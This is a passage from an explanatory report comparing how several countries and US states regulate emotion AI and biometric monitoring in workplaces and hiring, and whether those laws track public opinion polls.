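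Since 2020, Illinois has also required employers that use AI in video interviews to tell applicants about it, explain in general how it works and get their consent. Maryland requires a signed waiver before an employer uses face recognition in an interview. These laws prevent secret analysis, but an applicant who refuses may lose the chance of a job.

### The United Kingdom

UK data protection law requires an employer using emotion AI to have a lawful reason, act fairly and use no more data than necessary. In October 2022, the regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, warned organisations about emotion analysis and said it had yet to see any emotion analysis technology that met those requirements. The warning was not a ban, but a British employer would find it hard to ignore in court.

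The regulator has acted against a technology less intrusive than emotion reading. In February 2024, it ordered Serco Leisure to stop using face recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 workers. The company hadn't shown that it needed biometric data when less intrusive methods such as ID cards existed, and it hadn't offered staff a clear way to opt out. An employer that couldn't justify scanning workers' faces to record attendance would find it harder to justify scanning them to infer emotions.

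Britain has loosened its rules on algorithmic management while California has tightened its own. A 2025 British law allows software alone to make more decisions, although people keep the right to contest important ones and have a human review them.

### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, is intended to speed up the development and use of AI. It sets no fines and bans no uses. Employers must still follow the country's privacy law, which requires them to specify why they are collecting personal data. That could stop an employer from secretly using security cameras to detect workers' moods, but not from doing so openly.

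South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, treats AI used in important judgements about people, such as hiring, as "high-impact", which brings duties on risk management, explanation and human oversight. Unlike the EU's AI Act, it has no list of banned uses. A Korean company could therefore use emotion AI in interviews if it met those duties, whereas on the European Commission's reading a company in the EU couldn't. Since 2024, Korean privacy law has also given people the right to refuse fully automated decisions that seriously affect them, or to demand an explanation.

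China's Personal Information Protection Law treats biometric data as sensitive, so anyone who processes it needs a specific purpose and must show that the processing is necessary. But the law lets employers process personal data without consent when they need to do so to manage staff under properly adopted workplace rules. It took effect in November 2021, the same month the office studied by Sun began recording its workers' faces. It's unclear how much consent the law requires for a wellbeing programme like that office's.

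### Brazil and Australia

Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house. The Senate's version would class emotion recognition, recruitment software and systems that evaluate workers as high-risk, which would regulate them without banning them. Brazil's data protection law already lets people ask for a review of decisions made solely by automated processing.

Australia's federal Privacy Act largely exempts private employers' handling of the employee records they hold. In 2019, the Fair Work Commission ruled that this exemption doesn't apply to data an employer has yet to collect. It therefore found that an employer had unfairly dismissed Jeremy Lee, a sawmill worker who refused to sign in with a fingerprint scanner. The same reasoning could help a worker who refuses to have their face or voice analysed.

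In New South Wales, employers normally have to give staff 14 days' notice before monitoring them by camera, computer or tracking device.

### Does the law follow public opinion?

The strictest rules, in the EU and California, now ban the analysis of employees' expressions, a practice that 70% of Americans opposed in the Pew survey. California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) cites polls showing that workers across the political spectrum strongly favour the new California laws.

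Ingber and Andalibi treated Americans' discomfort with emotion AI as a reason to regulate emotion data. That is a reasonable conclusion, but people can dislike a practice and still prefer to leave it to employers and unions rather than have a law against it. The Eurobarometer survey measured support for rules more directly, and 72% of people in the EU said rules limiting automated monitoring at work were important.

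If legislators set their priorities by Ingber and Andalibi's results, they would address job interviews early, because interviews caused particular unease, but California's ban leaves them out. Algorithmic management shows a similar mismatch. Pew found more opposition to AI making final hiring decisions (71%) than to using AI analysis to decide whom to fire (55%), but SB 947 restricts only discipline and dismissal. Part of the reason may be that employees have unions to lobby for them and applicants mostly don't.

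Comparing countries doesn't settle whether law follows public opinion. Japan has lighter rules than the EU, and in Ho's survey of Japanese adults, more people were positive than negative about emotion AI at work. That fits the idea that it does, but most respondents were neutral, and a government that wants faster AI adoption would have a reason to avoid strict rules whatever the public thought. Within the EU, the same ban applies in Germany, where 14% of people view digital monitoring at work positively, and in Malta, where 63% do.

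The timing also doesn't show whether public opinion influenced the law. Pew's interviews took place almost four years before California acted, and Congress has not passed comprehensive AI regulation in the meantime. The Eurobarometer interviews began in April 2024, after the European Parliament had voted for the AI Act, so their results can't have influenced that vote. A ban may also change opinion by making people think of a technology as dangerous.

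The changes to AB 1883 brought it closer to public opinion. The April draft would have let employers use face recognition only to unlock devices and secure areas, not to record attendance. Pew found that more Americans favour using it for attendance (45%) than oppose it (35%), and legislators dropped the restriction. They kept the ban on inferring emotions, which has far more public support. But business groups had also lobbied against the face recognition limits, and Pew's results don't explain why legislators removed workers' right to sue and the bill's coverage of contractors.
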